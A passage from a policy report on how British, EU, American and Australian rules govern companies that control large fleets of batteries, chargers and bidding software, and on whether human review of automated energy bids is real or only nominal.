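Britain has gone further towards regulating companies by what they can switch on and off, though neither of its schemes is in force. One would license companies that control car chargers, heating, batteries and private electric cars for households and small businesses. According to the UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), applications will open in March 2027, subject to Parliament's approval, and the licence will become compulsory a year later.

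The licence as first proposed had no minimum size, according to the law firm CMS's guide, *Smart Secure Electricity System (SSES) Programme*. In August 2026 the government asked whether to exempt small companies, because compliance could cost some of them more than 10% of their revenue. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) considers cut-offs of 1, 5, 10 and 35 MW, the largest being about 7,000 devices of 5 kW each. The department expects an incident at one exempt controller to be local and brief.

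That reasoning repeats the aggregation problem, with companies in place of devices. Twenty exempt companies with 30 MW each would control 600 MW, and one fault could affect all of it if they rented the same control platform. The platform's supplier would need a licence only if it created or changed the control signals. The department also considered withdrawing the exemption from companies whose devices are clustered in one area, but found this too complex for the first phase.

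The other scheme is a cyber-security law for companies that can control 300 MW or more. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Large Load Controllers* (2026), Britain currently has no legal cyber-security requirements for these companies, which rely mostly on voluntary codes. NESO helped choose 300 MW as the size at which a compromised controller could affect an already weakened grid. The UK government's *Large load controllers* gives the example of malware disabling the control systems of a company with 500 MW, so that demand suddenly drops. The same regime covers cables to other countries only from 1 GW, according to CMS's *UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

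A company would add up the rated capacity of every relevant device it can control, whether or not it normally does so. These devices include public chargers and large batteries. A company would reach the 300 MW threshold with 6,000 chargers of 50 kW, or with 60,000 home batteries. The department also wants to include intermediaries that create or change control signals, if they reach the threshold themselves. A software supplier that runs many owners' batteries might therefore qualify even if none of the owners does.

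The proposed scope still leaves out some ways of affecting many devices at once. Manufacturers that send firmware updates would be exempt, although such updates caused the wrong settings at Hornsdale and in some home batteries during AEMO's trial. So would companies that only send out prices or weather data, and manufacturers whose cloud software adjusts a device purely for its owner's benefit. The reasoning is that none of them manages load for the grid, but a faulty update can switch off a battery whatever the manufacturer's purpose. Large controllers would have to manage risks from their suppliers, which would close part of this gap.

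The bill is nearly through Parliament. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered amendments on 24 November and that the House of Lords will take it up again on 7 December. In June the department expected the law to take effect around autumn 2027, and proposed giving companies until the end of 2029 to meet its full security standard. The government wants flexible consumption to grow from 2.5 GW in 2023 to between 10 and 12 GW by 2030, so most of that growth could come before companies have to meet the full standard.

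### American and European rules

FERC's Order No. 2222 of 2020 requires the American market operators it regulates, which don't include ERCOT, to let groups of devices totalling at least 100 kW take part. American reliability standards mostly cover plants with a shared connection to the high-voltage grid, which a fleet of home batteries doesn't have.

The EU's general cyber-security directive, NIS2, covers aggregators, but normally only those with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover and assets. A company with 40 staff and modest revenue could run 100,000 batteries and stay outside it, unless a national government decided the company was critical. A separate EU code for electricity, in force since 2024, reflects the danger better because it classifies companies by how much an attack on them could disrupt the grid.

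| Rule | What it measures | Size | Duty above that size | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian registration | Each connection point | 5 MW | Register, if a battery | In force |
| Australian generator scheduling | Each generator | 30 MW | Normally follow dispatch | In force |
| Australian visibility proposal | Each aggregator of household devices | 30 MW | Submit bids | AEMO's advice due this month |
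| British load-control licence | Each company | No minimum yet | Hold a licence | Compulsory from March 2028 |
| UK cyber-security threshold | Each company | 300 MW | Manage cyber risks and report incidents | Bill before Parliament |
| EU NIS2 directive | Each company | 50 staff or €10 million | Manage cyber risks and report incidents | In force |

A company that crosses any of these size thresholds takes on new duties but can keep adding devices. Large generators have no simple size limit either, but grid operators hold reserve against losing the biggest one. They could do the same for a 500 MW fleet under one controller and charge the aggregator for any extra reserve. That would give the aggregator a reason to divide the fleet between independent systems.

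### Who approved what

The table compares the main deployments by how much power the software moves and how fast, who can override it, who is accountable for it, and how it got its authority.

| Case | Power and speed | Who can override | Who answers | Approval, cap or test | What grew without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling | Cooling at several sites, every five minutes | Site operators | Google | Google approved direct control within narrow limits | Nothing apparent |
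| ERCOT's dispatch program | The whole market, about every five minutes | Control-room staff | ERCOT | Closed-loop tests before launch | Reliance on owners' battery data |
| Texas household pilot | Up to 500 MW, about every five minutes | Aggregators and ERCOT | Aggregators | ERCOT's size limit | Little so far |
| South Australian housing scheme | 37 MW, within seconds for reserve | The aggregator | AGL, previously Tesla | Public funding in stages and AEMO registration | Control passed to AGL by a sale |
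| Californian home batteries | 539 MW in one test, usually with a day's notice | Aggregators, and some households | Aggregators, through their payments | State budget and regular tests | One manufacturer's share |
| Australian home batteries, mostly outside VPPs | Almost 600 MW off the evening peak | Each household | Each household, for its own bill | Local connection rules | The combined effect |
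| Large-battery bidding in the NEM | A 9 GW fleet, every five minutes | Owners, mostly through settings | Owners, and possibly suppliers | AEMO registers each battery, but nobody certifies the bidding software | Two suppliers' share and the number of rebids |

### Where someone did decide

The Texas pilot is strong evidence against the argument that control grows by aggregation without any checkpoint. ERCOT had to consider the total again before it could raise the pilot's size limit. It did so because enrolment was getting close to the limit, so the cap has served more to trigger a review than to stop growth.

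The South Australian housing scheme also had a planned total from the start, and governments paid for it in stages. California sets the scale of its battery scheme through the state budget.

AEMO's registration for frequency reserve is a real test too, but a firmware update can undo the result later, as at Hornsdale.

Control expanded most deliberately in the cooling trials. The data-centre operator in China put more air-handling units under its learned controller in stages. At each stage, the operator could compare energy use and temperatures with those under the old controller, and switch back if the results were poor. An aggregator that grows from 10,000 homes to 100,000 has no such comparison, because ordinary results don't show the risk of a simultaneous failure.

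Authority has also moved back towards grid operators. ERCOT's program took over dividing battery capacity between energy and reserve, and a 2024 rule in the NEM requires AEMO's approval for changes to batteries' frequency settings. The Dutch network operators' proposed speed limit failed because nobody could check who was complying. Operators seem to take back authority more easily when they already run the calculation or can measure whether companies comply.

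These examples probably make explicit permission look more common than it is, because a decision to raise a cap is documented with a date and a number. Gradual growth has no such record, so someone has to add up the devices afterwards to notice it, as Eschenbaum did for bidding software.

### Review that exists only on paper

Software can also gain authority without a large fleet or any new formal permission. When it makes more decisions per hour than a person can follow, a battery's owner may still have the right to check every bid but no longer have the time.

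An energy bid in the NEM contains up to 5,760 quantities, because it covers 288 intervals with ten price bands for charging and ten for discharging. A trader who rebids each of ten batteries every five minutes has 30 seconds for each rebid. Modo Energy counted 30,000 energy bids a day across the market in 2025, or about 100 every five minutes, compared with about 17 in 2021. Unless the number of traders also grew sixfold, each bid now gets less human attention.

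By contrast, ERCOT's orders for extra plants to start covered only 26 units in all of June 2026, so a person could reasonably consider each one.

The AER's warning about bids that an owner can't check concerns only whether review is possible. It doesn't require anyone to review a given share of bids, or to have a minimum time to do so. An owner could therefore meet the AER's expectation with a control that nobody has used for a year. Eschenbaum calls battery owners the "nominal decision-makers", which doesn't fit Fluence's account of its customers.

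A count of overrides would help, but a low count could mean that nobody was looking or that the bids were good. A better check would be to insert faulty bids, such as offers of more reserve than the battery can deliver, into a simulated session and record how many the traders catch and how quickly.

Keeping a review step that no one really carries out may be worse than openly removing it. When Google gave its cooling software direct control, it added automatic limits and a fallback to the old rules. A battery owner who wrongly believes that a trader is checking the bids has less reason to pay for such safeguards.

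### Which explanation fits which case

Control grew by explicit permission in the cooling systems, ERCOT's dispatch program and the Texas pilot. The same is true of most of the South Australian housing scheme, although the sale to AGL transferred control of thousands of batteries at once without changing any of them.

Large-battery bidding fits the aggregation argument better than most household schemes, even though every battery is big enough to need registration. AEMO approved the batteries and each owner chose a supplier, but nobody decided that two suppliers' programs should run 4.5 GW, thirty times Hornsdale's present capacity. A regulator who measures concentration by owner will miss that total. In the intervals where Eschenbaum found that batteries seemed to protect each other's profits, each supplier's capacity near the market price belonged to 2.2 companies on average. About 83%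 of the protected profit belonged to companies other than the one whose bid Eschenbaum altered.

The AER (2026) expects owners who use an outside supplier to ensure their bids are independent and reflect their own commercial aims. An owner can check its own settings, but not how the supplier's program treats other customers. Paper review therefore makes the aggregation problem worse, because the people with formal authority can't see the total either. Still, the 4.5 GW is not under a single point of control, because owners set their own limits and can change supplier. A shared fault would have to get past those limits to affect every battery.

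Home batteries outside VPPs fit only part of the argument. Nobody approved their combined effect on the evening peak, but no single company controls them all, so a rule for large controllers wouldn't cover them. They act together because the sun sets at about the same time for everyone and many households face similar tariffs.

Hornsdale's wrong setting in 2019 fits none of these explanations, because an update replaced an approved number at a single site. Capping the site's size or having a trader review its bids would not have prevented that, and the approval needed to cover later changes.

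How concentrated control is in California depends on whether one counts aggregators or manufacturers. Only Sunrun's output in the July 2025 test would have exceeded Britain's proposed 300 MW threshold. The British rule would use rated capacity, however, and Tesla might also exceed the threshold on that measure. Tesla also made most of the batteries, including many in Sunrun's fleet. The state chose to pay for the scheme and households chose to join, but those decisions did not limit how much of the fleet a single firmware update could reach.
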